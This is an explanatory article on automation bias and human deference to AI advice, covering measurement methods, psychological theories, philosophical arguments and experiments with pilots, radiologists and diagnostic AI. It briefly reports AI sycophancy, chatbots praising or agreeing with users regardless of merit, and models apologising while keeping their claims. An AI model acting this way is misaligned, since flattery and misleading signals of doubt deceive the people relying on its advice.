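# Deference to authoritative-seeming machines: status, ego and the human oversight of AI advice

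## What deference to machines is and how it is measured

Deference to a machine means adopting its answer because the machine gave it, rather than because one has checked it. People defer to navigation apps, medical decision aids and chatbots every day, usually without harm because the machine is usually right. Research on this habit began to develop in the 1990s, when computers were taking over much of the flying of airliners, and has grown as AI systems have begun to advise doctors, police officers, programmers and the general public. Much of this research examines how people respond to advice depending on how expert the machine seems and how invested they are in being right.

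A police investigation in Fargo, North Dakota, went wrong in this way. In April and May 2025 a woman with a forged military ID took tens of thousands of dollars from other people's accounts at banks in the city. Tom's Hardware reported that detectives ran surveillance footage through facial recognition software, which matched it to Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee. A detective compared photographs and accepted the match. Police arrested Lipps in July 2025, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026), and she spent nearly six months in jail. Her bank records showed she was more than 1,200 miles away at the time of the crimes. Fargo's interim police chief later told A&E that "our initial investigation could have been more complete."

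The detective did make a limited check. But facial recognition software picks people because they resemble the face in the footage, so a wrong match will often look right to a person who compares the faces again. The bank records were evidence that didn't depend on resemblance. Lipps says she went free after talking with a detective for five minutes about where she had been.

### The main terms

Deference to a machine can be sensible, as when someone accepts a calculator's answer without redoing the sum. Automation bias is the narrower idea of giving an automated system's output more weight than its reliability warrants, instead of checking other evidence. To call a case of deference biased, one needs to know how often the machine errs and what else the person could have consulted.

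A commission error is acting on wrong advice from a machine, as the Fargo police did. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. The detectives would have made an omission error if the software had failed to pick out the real culprit and they had dropped her from their inquiries for that reason. Omission errors are harder to find afterwards because there is no action for a reviewer to question.

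Overreliance is accepting advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting advice that is right. Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 paper on how people use automation, called these misuse and disuse. Neither term implies a motive. A radiologist who studies a scan for ten minutes, misses the flaw in the machine's reading and accepts it has over-relied on the machine without deferring to it. If she instead signs off fifty correct readings without checking them, she has deferred fifty times without over-relying.

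Reliance also differs from trust. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats reliance as something people do and trust as a state of mind. A clerk with too many files may rely on a system they distrust because it saves time, so questionnaires about trust are a weak guide to deference.

Complacency means too little monitoring. A pilot who stops scanning the gauges because the autopilot has always worked is complacent, even though years may pass without an error. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) describes complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena in which attention is central. They overlap only partly, because a person can look straight at contrary evidence and still side with the machine.

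Status is the standing that makes others give a source's word extra weight, such as rank, credentials or a reputation for skill. Software can look like an expert even though it holds no rank. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) does so through citations, well-structured answers, assertive phrasing and a confident tone. A model can have all of these and still be wrong. It may lack calibration, the match between how sure a source sounds, or a person feels, and how often they are right.

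Ego is a person's stake in seeing themselves, and being seen, as competent and right. It may lead an expert to dismiss good advice, or to welcome bad advice that confirms what they already thought. Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or praise the user regardless of merit, produces plenty of bad advice of this kind.

Human oversight is any arrangement in which a person can check, correct or stop an AI system's output before it takes effect. Oversight adds little if the person defers to the system.

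### Where the term automation bias comes from

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea of automation bias in the 1990s, in cockpit research for NASA. By then, flight computers flew the aircraft, navigated, calculated fuel-efficient routes and diagnosed faults. Airlines and regulators had introduced them to reduce human error, but Mosier, Skitka and their co-workers suspected that the computers were also creating new kinds of error.

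The phrase "automation bias" was in print by 1996, when it appeared in the subtitle of *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996). In August of that year, *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) still referred tentatively to "a possible 'automation bias'". By 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues were calling the bias "recently documented" in a study of pilots who flew aircraft with electronic displays. They defined it as the omission and commission errors that come from using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a heuristic being a mental shortcut.

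In *Automation*, the final report to NASA on a later set of experiments, Skitka counts two rather different failures as commission errors. A person may follow the machine without looking at the other instruments, or may see that they contradict it and follow it anyway.

Later writers have sometimes changed the meaning of automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, describes it as a tendency to regard automated suggestions as infallible. The original definition does not require this belief. Skitka's participants estimated their automated aid's reliability at about 81% or 82% on average, below the actual 94%, and still made both kinds of error.

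### Measuring deference in numerical estimates

When the answer is a number, researchers usually measure the weight of advice. A participant makes a first estimate, sees the machine's advice and then gives a final estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone first guesses 100, receives advice of 160 and settles on 130. The person has moved 30 of the 60 units toward the advice, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the person adopted it fully.

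Rosbach and colleagues describe several cases that the formula handles awkwardly. Someone who reacts against the advice and drops to 90 gets a negative weight, while someone who overshoots to 190 gets 1.5. If the first estimate equals the advice, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. Researchers often clip out-of-range values to 0 or 1, which can hide how far people moved. An alternative version divides the distance moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the advice. It stays between 0 and 1 but loses the direction of the error. In the example, a final estimate of 145 and an overshoot to 190 both score 0.75.

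The usual benchmark is a weight of 0.5 for an honest adviser as good as oneself, because averaging two independent and equally good estimates tends to cancel some of the error in each. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about 30% of the way toward outside advice. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting, which means giving one's own opinion more weight than an equally good adviser's. The benchmark shifts with the quality of the adviser. A weight of 0.9 may be sensible if the machine is far more accurate than its user, but it is automation bias if the machine is poor, so the formula alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

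### Measuring deference in yes-or-no decisions

Many decisions are choices between separate options rather than points on a scale, such as whether to approve a loan or order a medical scan. The simplest measure for these decisions is agreement, the share of final decisions that match the machine's, but agreement alone is weak evidence of deference.

Suppose a machine makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, and a user accepts 76 of the right ones and 14 of the wrong ones. Agreement is 90%, underreliance is 5% (4 of the 80 right recommendations rejected) and overreliance is 70% (14 of the 20 wrong ones accepted). A second user could also reach 90% agreement by accepting all 80 right recommendations and 10 wrong ones, and a third by accepting 70 right ones and all 20 wrong ones. If there are only two possible answers, so that rejecting a wrong recommendation means giving the right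 answer, the three users end up correct in 82, 90 and 70 cases.

Overreliance alone is no better a measure, since a user who rejects all advice gets a perfect score of zero. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) propose using signal detection theory to model how people check AI output. This method measures how well people distinguish good output from bad separately from how readily they accept any output. The first user above accepts 95% of right advice and 70% of wrong advice. Converted to positions on the normal curve, those rates are about 1.1 standard deviations apart. A gap of zero would mean that the user accepts right and wrong advice equally often.

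Agreement has another flaw, which Ibrahim and colleagues point out: people often agree with the machine because they already held the same view. The remedy is to ask for an answer before showing the advice. The switch rate is then the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the machine's answer. Suppose that the first user had answered beforehand, with these results:

| Machine's recommendation | Cases | User already agreed | User first disagreed | Then switched | Kept own answer |
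|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 71 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Wrong | 20 | 9 | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

The switch rate is 10 out of 20, or 50%. Only ten of the 90 agreements came from answers the user changed after the advice. Five of those changes were for the better and five for the worse, so the user was right 82 times both before and after the advice.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025), a study of people working with AI assistants, counts overreliance and underreliance only when the person and the assistant initially disagree. By that measure, the same user's overreliance falls from 70% to 45% (5 of 11), and underreliance rises from 5% to 44% (4 of 9). *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports the complements of these rates, which are how often people switch when they disagree with a machine that is right and how often they keep their answer when it is wrong. Rosbach and colleagues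 count what medical researchers call negative consultations, in which someone gives up a right answer for the machine's wrong one. Our user had five, which is 5% of all cases or 45% of the chances to make that mistake. Comparing two published rates of "overreliance" therefore requires checking their denominators.

Researchers have not settled on one measure of deference. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 13 reported overreliance and 8 reported underreliance. In 20 of the 22, people decided before seeing the advice. That order lets researchers measure how often people switch to the machine's answer (the switch rate), but thinking before seeing that answer is known to reduce deference. These experiments may therefore understate deference in offices where the machine's answer is on the screen from the start.

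Measures that depend on disagreement also miss the effects of flattery. If a sycophantic chatbot endorses a user's mistaken view, the user has no different answer to switch to, and in a numerical task the weight of advice is undefined. Any harm would come from the user becoming more confident or skipping a check they would otherwise have made, and researchers have to measure those effects directly.

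The standard measures are hard to apply to chatbots for other reasons too. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a conversation has no single moment when the user accepts the advice, that a user may take one paragraph of an answer and discard the next, and that questions about careers or relationships have no answer key. They suggest tracking how much of the chatbot's text users keep in their final drafts, and whether users open the sources. These are still proposals, with less of a track record than the switch rate.

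Outside the laboratory, it can be hard to establish whether a machine was involved at all. In January 2026 the chief constable of West Midlands Police in England apologised to members of Parliament for an error in the intelligence behind a ban on visiting football fans. His force had cited a match that never took place. He had earlier told them that the force did not use AI and that the error came from one person's Google search, but it came from Microsoft's Copilot assistant, according to The Guardian's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026).

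### Why researchers give wrong or random advice

The main problem in designing a study of deference is that following good advice is sensible. If a machine is right 99 times in 100, a user who checks everything and a user who checks nothing will hand in work that differs only in the one case the machine gets wrong. Researchers therefore deliberately include cases where the machine is wrong.

In Skitka's NASA experiment, eighty students did simulated flight tasks on a computer, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction six times. Skitka's team told the students who had the aid that it could fail and that their other instruments were always accurate, so they had no good reason to follow it when those instruments contradicted it. The students without the aid faced the same six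 unannounced events, and their misses showed how many to expect from ordinary inattention. Commission errors, in which a student follows a wrong instruction, have no such baseline because the students without the aid received no instructions from one.

Another method is to assign the advice by coin flip. On a question with two answers, a person who ignores such advice will match it about half the time, however skilled they are, so any agreement above 50% comes from the advice. If people match it 65% of the time, they have in effect adopted it blindly in 30% of cases and ignored it in the other 70%, where chance produces the remaining 35 points of agreement. Random assignment also removes the problem of shared opinions, because the advice doesn't reflect any judgment about the question.

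Both methods isolate the machine's influence, but whether that influence is a bias depends on what the participants knew. A participant who believes the experimenter's claim that a coin-flip adviser is accurate, and has no way to check it, may be reasoning soundly. Skitka's design better supports the conclusion that the influence is a bias, because the students had better evidence in front of them and knew it was better.

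Planted errors also have drawbacks. If they come often, participants may learn to distrust the machine within the session, and if they are cruder than real systems' mistakes, people will catch them too easily. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or online crowd workers, and in 7 the "AI" was a simulation. Such experiments are good at showing that a machine's advice influences people, and in which direction, but they are a much poorer guide to how often a detective with a case to close would defer to it.

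## Why people defer, and when they should

Some explanations of why people defer to software come from research on deference between people, including studies of hunters, healers and financial advisers. Others apply only to machines. The explanations lead to different predictions about who will defer and what would make them stop.

### Prestige and dominance

In *The evolution of prestige* (2001), Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White distinguish two ways of gaining high rank. Dominant people get deference by force or the threat of it, while prestigious people are given it freely by others who admire their skill and hope to learn it. In their theory, people who copied the best hunters or healers did better than people who copied at random, so natural selection favoured an inclination to seek out skilled people and flatter them for access.

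Skill can be hard to judge, since even a good hunter of large, scattered animals may come home with nothing because of bad luck. Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige-biased social learning*, explain that learners can avoid having to judge skill themselves by noticing whom others already watch, copy and defer to. They note that this theory predicts people will rely on prestige most when they cannot judge success directly, and when they are young or new to a field. It also predicts that prestigious people will have influence in matters outside their expertise.

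For AI, this suggests that people will treat a system's popularity as evidence of its quality, that novices will defer more than experts, and that a chatbot famous for writing code will get undeserved credit for its opinion on a rash. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, call this last mistake the fallacy of composition.

Prestige is an imperfect guide to skill even among people. Jiménez and Mesoudi describe a study of the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, in which men with a reputation for hunting had better aim with a bow and knew more about animal calls, but did not have sharper eyesight. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, knowledge of medicinal plants did not predict which men villagers named as important. Most nominations went to men in formal positions, so that study may have measured power more than prestige.

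People may defer to software because of dominance. The software itself can't threaten them, but institutions can penalise them for disagreeing with it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think that tools for predicting reoffending were especially reliable but preferred to use them because doing so reduced the risk to themselves. Physicians who depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, a system that guides prescribing, may be flagged as "overprescribers" and can even lose their licences. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count such cases as automation bias, because the person need not trust the machine. Teaching these judges and physicians about the machine's flaws would probably change little, since many of them already know about them.

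### The confidence heuristic

People often take how sure someone sounds as a sign of how much they know. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), Price and Stone asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who judged how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and in the two later experiments the advisers' confidence also affected how knowledgeable they seemed.

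This habit, the confidence heuristic, works well enough when speakers are honest and know their own limits. It fails when a source sounds equally sure of everything. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) draws on a distinction from the study of conversation between a speaker's right or access to knowledge and how certain the speaker sounds. People who use the confidence heuristic mistake sounding certain for having that right or access. We should therefore expect a machine to gain influence if its designers make it sound surer, even if its accuracy stays the same.

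Confidence doesn't sway everyone equally. According to *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, people who think reflectively rate moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. Advisers who make several predictions can also look more expert by lowering their average confidence and varying it more between predictions. A listener can reasonably infer that an adviser who is sure of some forecasts and doubtful about others is paying attention to the evidence for each.

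### Beliefs about machines

The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar proposed in 2008 that people apply a "machine heuristic", assuming that anything a machine produces is objective and free of human bias. Unlike prestige, which depends on a particular source's reputation, this heuristic can apply to any machine. An older experiment by Dijkstra and co-workers, described by Jovchevski and colleagues, fits the idea. The researchers gave 84 students identical reasoning, attributed either to a human adviser or to an expert system (a program that applies specialists' rules). The students found the reasoning more objective and rational when they thought it came from the program.

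Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues described a related belief, the "perfect automation schema", that automation will perform almost without fault. In their 2002 study, most participants expected an automated aid to outperform a human one by a wide margin before they had seen either at work. A machine's error contradicts this belief, while a human colleague's error changes little because people already expect colleagues to slip up now and then. People who hold the schema should therefore rely on a machine too much until its first obvious mistake, and too little afterwards. Psychologists now call the later reaction algorithm aversion, in which people reject a program after seeing it err, even when it still performs better than they do.

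Explaining why a machine errs can restore some of the trust people lose when it makes mistakes, even when that trust is misplaced. Dzindolet's team found that participants trusted an aid more after learning why it might err, although the researchers had told them that it made twice as many errors as the participants did.

A belief in near-perfection cannot explain everything, however. The students in Skitka's NASA experiment underestimated their aid's reliability and followed its wrong instructions anyway.

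Chatbots also lead people to believe that the machine has something like a mind. Many display a "chain of thought", which is text that resembles a person reasoning step by step, or a summary of one. Lack and colleagues argue that such text makes it natural to see the software as something that could judge a case, but that this alone does not lead anyone to defer to it. Most people would be a poor choice for working out a drug dose, even though they have minds. On this view, people defer because they think the machine knows more than they do. The argument is theoretical and does not establish how much a visible chain of thought increases deference.

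### Attention and effort

Someone may also accept a machine's answer without any strong belief about machines, because checking takes effort. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's account of attention, a person with several things to watch spends less time on the one that rarely goes wrong. They found in their review that automation bias tends to increase when the aid recommends a specific action instead of supporting the user's own analysis, and when it doesn't show users how confident it is in each case. Workload, time pressure and accountability also affect it.

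Divided attention doesn't seem to fully explain automation bias, because the bias also appears when people have only one thing to do. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found it in single tasks such as looking for cancer on scans and interpreting heart traces. Saving effort could still play a part, since a radiologist with one scan to read can still read it quickly.

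People also look less closely at what they trust, and Parasuraman and Manzey describe both complacency and automation bias as responses to too much trust in the system. In earlier work by Skitka's team, where all the relevant information was in plain view, participants who believed that computers make better decisions were much more likely to follow advice that contradicted that information. In the team's later experiments, finding the information took more vigilance, and the same belief was only weakly related to commission errors. Beliefs about machines may therefore matter most when checking is easy, while effort may matter most when it is hard.

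Researchers know less about what happens when people look at contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway. People might weigh the evidence and decide the machine is more likely to be right, or they might look at the evidence without taking it in. Only the first involves a judgment about the machine, but Parasuraman and Manzey found little evidence to distinguish the two.

### Trust in the machine and confidence in oneself

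In the early 1990s John Lee and Neville Moray studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant, who could choose between manual and automatic control. They proposed that the choice depends on the difference between people's trust in the automation and their confidence in their own ability. People tend to hand over control when their trust is higher and keep it when their self-confidence is higher.

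This account predicts that deference can change while the machine stays the same. A beginner and an expert may trust a system equally, yet only the beginner relies on it. An expert who has just made an embarrassing mistake may start to rely on it too. Questionnaires about trust in the machine therefore need to be paired with a measure of people's confidence in their own judgment.

People need feedback to learn how much to trust a machine and how much to trust themselves. Lack and colleagues give the example of a washing machine that uses AI to predict when a cycle will end. Its owner can compare each prediction with the clock and soon learns how far to believe it. Someone who asks a chatbot about a legal dispute may never get to check the answer that way. People can also misjudge their own ability, and egocentric discounting suggests that they are often overconfident.

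### What to do when the two disagree

If trust and self-confidence matched real accuracy, Lee and Moray's comparison would often be the right one to make. Suppose a question has two answers that are equally likely beforehand, and that a machine gets such questions right 85% of the time and a person 70%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the person is no more likely to be wrong when the machine is wrong.

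Out of 1,000 questions, the machine is right and the person wrong on 255 (0.85 × 0.30 × 1,000). The person is right and the machine wrong on 105 (0.15 × 0.70 × 1,000). The machine is therefore right in 255 of their 360 disagreements, or about 71%.

A person who knows these figures and nothing else should take the machine's answer every time. That yields 850 right answers, against 700 for someone who ignores the machine and 775 for someone who tosses a coin to settle each disagreement.

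In practice, errors are seldom independent. A blurred scan can mislead a radiologist and a machine alike. The table keeps their accuracies at 70% and 85% and changes only how often both are wrong about the same question:

| Questions both get wrong, per 1,000 | Disagreements | Machine right when they disagree | Both right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 450 | 67% | 100% |
| 45 (independent errors) | 360 | 71% | 93% |
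| 100 | 250 | 80% | 87% |
| 150 | 150 | 100% | 82% |

Shared errors strengthen the case for following the machine in a disagreement. The person makes 300 errors and the machine 150. Errors they share don't cause disagreements, so when they disagree, the person is wrong at least twice as often as the machine. Shared errors also make agreement less reassuring, because the two are less likely to catch each other's mistakes.

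The assumption of even odds matters too. Suppose one patient in ten has a disease, and the machine and the person are each as accurate with sick patients as with healthy ones. When the machine reports the disease and the person doubts it, the machine is right only about 21% of the time, but when the machine reports no disease and the person suspects one, the machine is right about 96% of the time. The average over all disagreements is still 71%, so a person who knew only the average would accept far too many false alarms.

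Private information can reverse the advice to defer. Suppose that in one case out of five the person knows something missing from the machine's data, and is right 95% of the time in those cases. For an overall average of 70%, the person must be right about 64% of the time in the rest. Assume again that the odds are even and errors are independent, and that the machine is still right 85% of the time in both groups of cases. The person is then right in about 77% of disagreements in the well-informed cases. Overriding the machine only in the well-informed cases raises overall accuracy from 85% to 87%. The detectives in Fargo could have obtained such information by asking Angela Lipps where she had been.

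The gain is small, and it depends on the person recognizing when they are well informed. If they feel well informed in one case out of five but are right in only 80% of those cases, the same policy lowers accuracy to 84%.

### Should the machine's word replace one's own reasons?

Philosophers had debated a similar question about human experts. Linda Zagzebski, in a 2012 book on epistemic authority (authority about what to believe), argued that an authority's word should pre-empt a person's own reasons, which means replacing them instead of joining them. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, formulates the same view for machines and traces its appeal to a "track-record" argument. Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

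1. On questions of a certain kind, the machine is right more often than the user.
2. The user has good grounds for believing so.
3. The user wants true beliefs about these questions, and as few false ones as possible.
4. A user who departs from the machine's answer for reasons of their own will, on average, lose more right answers than they gain.
5. The user should therefore let the machine's answer replace those reasons.

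The fourth step holds in the basic 85/70 example, where no way of combining the two verdicts does better than the machine alone. It fails when the person can recognise when they have private information. It can also fail when the answer is a number. Suppose the two sources' errors are independent and unbiased, and the person's average squared error is twice the machine's. An average that gives the machine two-thirds of the weight and the person one-third has a squared error a third lower than the machine's own, so discarding the person's estimate would waste information even though the machine is clearly better.

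The rival view is that the machine's word should join the user's other evidence. One way to set out the argument is:

1. The machine's answer is evidence, and a good record makes it strong evidence.
2. The user's own reasons are evidence too, unless the machine's answer already reflects them.
3. A rational belief takes account of all the evidence.
4. The user should therefore weigh the machine's answer together with those reasons.

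In the 85/70 example, both views lead the user to the machine's answer, but they differ over how sure the user should be. Someone who replaces their own reasons with the machine's answer will be 85% sure whether or not they first agreed with it. Someone who weighs both will be 93% sure after agreement and 71% sure after disagreement. For a doctor deciding whether to order another test, that gap could matter a great deal.

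Lange defends a version of the total-evidence view in which users defer by default to a machine with a well-established advantage. They should hold back when the question falls outside the domain where that advantage is established, when evidence suggests a systematic bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable human or machine disagrees, or when they have a reason, such as private information, that the machine plausibly did not take into account.

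Lange raises three objections to replacing one's own reasons with an authority's judgment, and thinks each is stronger when the authority is a machine. The simplest is that no authority considers everything. A system with an impressive record may lead users to assume that it has already accounted for everything they know. A defender of Zagzebski's view can answer that the record includes the cases where the system missed something. That answer works only for users who cannot tell which cases those are.

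Another objection is that the rule entrenches bad authorities, since members of a cult also let their leader's word replace their own reasons. Defenders can say that the rule applies only to genuine authorities and that identifying them is a separate problem, but people who use AI have to solve both problems at once. Lange adds that machines lack the hesitation and self-doubt that help people spot a failing expert. Chatbots now show something like doubt, but it is hard to interpret. Alnasser and colleagues tested how 14 models responded to simulated challenges to their answers. The models apologised, praised the user or otherwise sided with them socially in 85% of replies, but kept their original claim in 65%. Of the replies with an explicit apology, 59% still maintained the claim, so a user who took an apology as an admission of error would often be mistaken.

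Lange's remaining objection concerns understanding. A doctor who drops her own reasoning for an unexplained verdict has no reasoning to use if the verdict is wrong, and over time she may lose the skill to notice the error. The track-record argument omits this drawback because it is based only on how many beliefs about the questions at hand are true or false. A hospital that expects its system to fail occasionally might sensibly accept slightly worse answers today to keep its doctors in practice.

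Weighing all the evidence is hard for users, who must judge the machine's domain, its record and whether their own information is new to it, often in a hurry. They may also count the same evidence twice. A doctor who weighs a patient's smoking history against a machine's diagnosis, when the machine already had that history, gives it too much weight. People with a stake in being right can also easily believe that they know something the machine doesn't. Lange accepts that the approach is demanding, and holds that few systems yet meet the conditions for default deference, which include sustained accuracy and a way for users to detect when something has gone wrong.

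### What is wrong with automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues ask what makes automation bias a moral failing as well as a source of error. They call the bias weak when people never consult accessible evidence against the machine's advice, which the researchers treat as a kind of negligence. They call it strong when people consider that evidence and follow the advice anyway. Evidence is accessible only if someone with the right expertise could recognise it with their best effort. Errors don't count as automation bias if an impossible workload prevented people from checking.

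The strong form, which involves deference, is harder to condemn. A reviewer of Jovchevski and colleagues' paper objected that people who follow the machine against their own judgment may simply doubt that judgment, in which case deferring is rational. The researchers reply that people trust a machine too much when they trust it more than its performance warrants, however unsure of themselves they are. They imagine a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy, while a scoring system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data include too few gig workers, but follows the system because it has usually been right. This is a convincing case of bias, because the officer has a specific reason to doubt the system about this applicant. Under Lange's conditions, too, the officer should not defer.

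Their other evidence is less decisive. In Rosbach and colleagues' pathology study, experts gave up their own estimates for contradictory AI advice in 67 of 560 cases. The change improved accuracy in 29 cases and overturned an initially correct estimate in 38, which Jovchevski and colleagues treat as strong automation bias. But even a sensible policy overturns some correct answers. In the 85/70 example, a person who always follows the machine gives up a right answer 105 times in 1,000, and each case would look like bias if judged only by its outcome. The harmful changes in the pathology study did outnumber the helpful ones, which is better evidence of excessive trust, but a gap of nine cases is small.

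Jovchevski and colleagues argue that strong automation bias undermines a person's autonomy. They describe a radiologist who sees that a lung nodule has irregular edges and that the patient has smoked heavily. She judges that the nodule is probably not benign, yet discharges the patient because the system classed it as benign. Her action contradicts her belief. They concede that the contradiction disappears if she trusts the system more than herself, so they add that autonomy also requires the capacity to revise beliefs. One error need not shake her trust, but if she still trusts the system after a long run of errors, that capacity is impaired.

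They also attribute part of the problem to the workplace. If staff must write a justification when they reject the machine's recommendation but not when they accept it, they may gradually stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide. They then lose practice at making decisions, which makes them less qualified to decide.

Jovchevski and colleagues' last argument is about duty. Where lives or basic interests are at stake, people keep a human in the process so that someone will take responsibility for the reasons behind the decision. A machine's record of usually being right is a reason to trust it in general, but they think it is not enough to justify a grave decision about a particular person when there was evidence the other way. The argument has force if the human's role is to give an independent judgment, but less if the patient mainly wants the right diagnosis, because the machine's record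 is also evidence about that patient's case. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference may be rational when a system greatly outperforms people at a task they cannot verify, or could verify only by spending an unreasonable amount of time.

### When overriding the machine would be the mistake

Medical diagnosis may be approaching that situation. In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of a system called MAI-DxO. Earlier medical AI typically took in all of a patient's information at once. MAI-DxO works in steps, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). It has an AI model simulate a panel of clinical experts, who choose what to ask the patient and what to look for in the examination. The system then orders tests, uses the results to revise its hypotheses, and orders more tests if necessary.

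The researchers tested it on a benchmark from an earlier paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), which turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated encounters. In these, a doctor or a machine has to request each piece of information and decide when to commit to a diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports the results of the *Science* study. MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of these cases. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

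A diagnosis has many possible answers, so the machine and the physician can disagree and both be wrong. If their errors were independent, only the machine would be right in about 53% of the difficult cases, and only the physician, working with references, in about 6%. Independence is doubtful, but the machine would be right more often even without it. If physicians had solved every one of the 17% of cases the machine missed, the machine would still have been right and the physician wrong in 64%, nearly four times as many. In the emergency set, the same worst case has only the machine right in 53% of cases and only the physician right in 20%. A physician who overrode the machine at every disagreement would lose most of its advantage.

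These figures apply to individual physicians in simulated cases. As EconoTimes points out, the study did not include specialist teams or measure patient outcomes. A physician at the bedside may notice things that no one recorded, and such private information can justify overriding the system. Lack and colleagues also warn that much of the older research used to claim that AI outperforms clinicians was too poorly designed to support the claim. Microsoft's comparison is more direct, but it covers only diagnosis. The title of the company's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), suggests something much broader, and a reader who took it at face value might defer to the system on questions the study did not test.

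## Experiments in which the machine gives wrong advice

People who follow a good machine get more answers right overall, but they also repeat some of its errors. Since the 1990s researchers have measured how often this happens by planting errors in a machine's advice, and their results vary widely. In one study nearly all the professional pilots shut down an engine because of a false fire warning. In another, dermatologists relied little on an AI system.

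### Simulated flight

In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, an experiment with eighty students. Each student completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. Following a moving target with a joystick took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of the students had an automated aid and could check any of its messages by glancing at the gauges or the map, which were always right.

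According to Skitka's report to NASA, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, or 41%. Students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, or 65%. Only one student followed none, and 46% followed five or six.

Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. Those who thought it gave many wrong instructions followed fewer of them. Their doubts may have led them to check, or they may have begun to doubt the aid after checking, since a student who never looks at the gauges won't find out that an instruction is wrong.

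Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. Someone who looked only at those totals would keep the aid without noticing that, when it stayed silent, students who had it missed events more than 13 times as often as students who didn't.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' *Automation Bias* (1998) tested professional pilots on more realistic flights. They flew a simulator from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), virtually all of them shut down an engine when the alert system falsely reported that it was on fire, although the researchers had reminded them before the flight that they could check five other indicators of fire. Yet they said in a questionnaire afterwards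 that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Some pilots justified the shutdown by saying they remembered other indicators that confirmed the fire, but no such indicators had been present. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this "phantom memory". These pilots may have believed at the time that their instruments showed the same thing as the computer, in which case they did not knowingly choose the computer over the instruments. They could also have formed that belief afterwards, to make sense of what they had done.

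Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful people are more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

### Reading medical images

A pilot can compare a fire warning with other instruments, but a doctor often has only the scan itself and must compare the machine's interpretation with their own.

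In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The radiologists rated each mammogram on a standard scale of how suspicious it looked. The system's first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

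The ten correct cases gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system before it failed, much as a good hospital system would. Some of that trust was reasonable. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a success rate from a short record, adds one success and one failure to the record, so ten successes out of ten suggest an accuracy of 11 in 12, or about 92%. The system was right in only 70% of the later cases, but a radiologist could learn this only by disagreeing with it.

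These percentages probably overstate the harm from wrong advice, because they compare different mammograms and include no readings without the system. Correct suggestions may have raised the higher figures, and the mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read.

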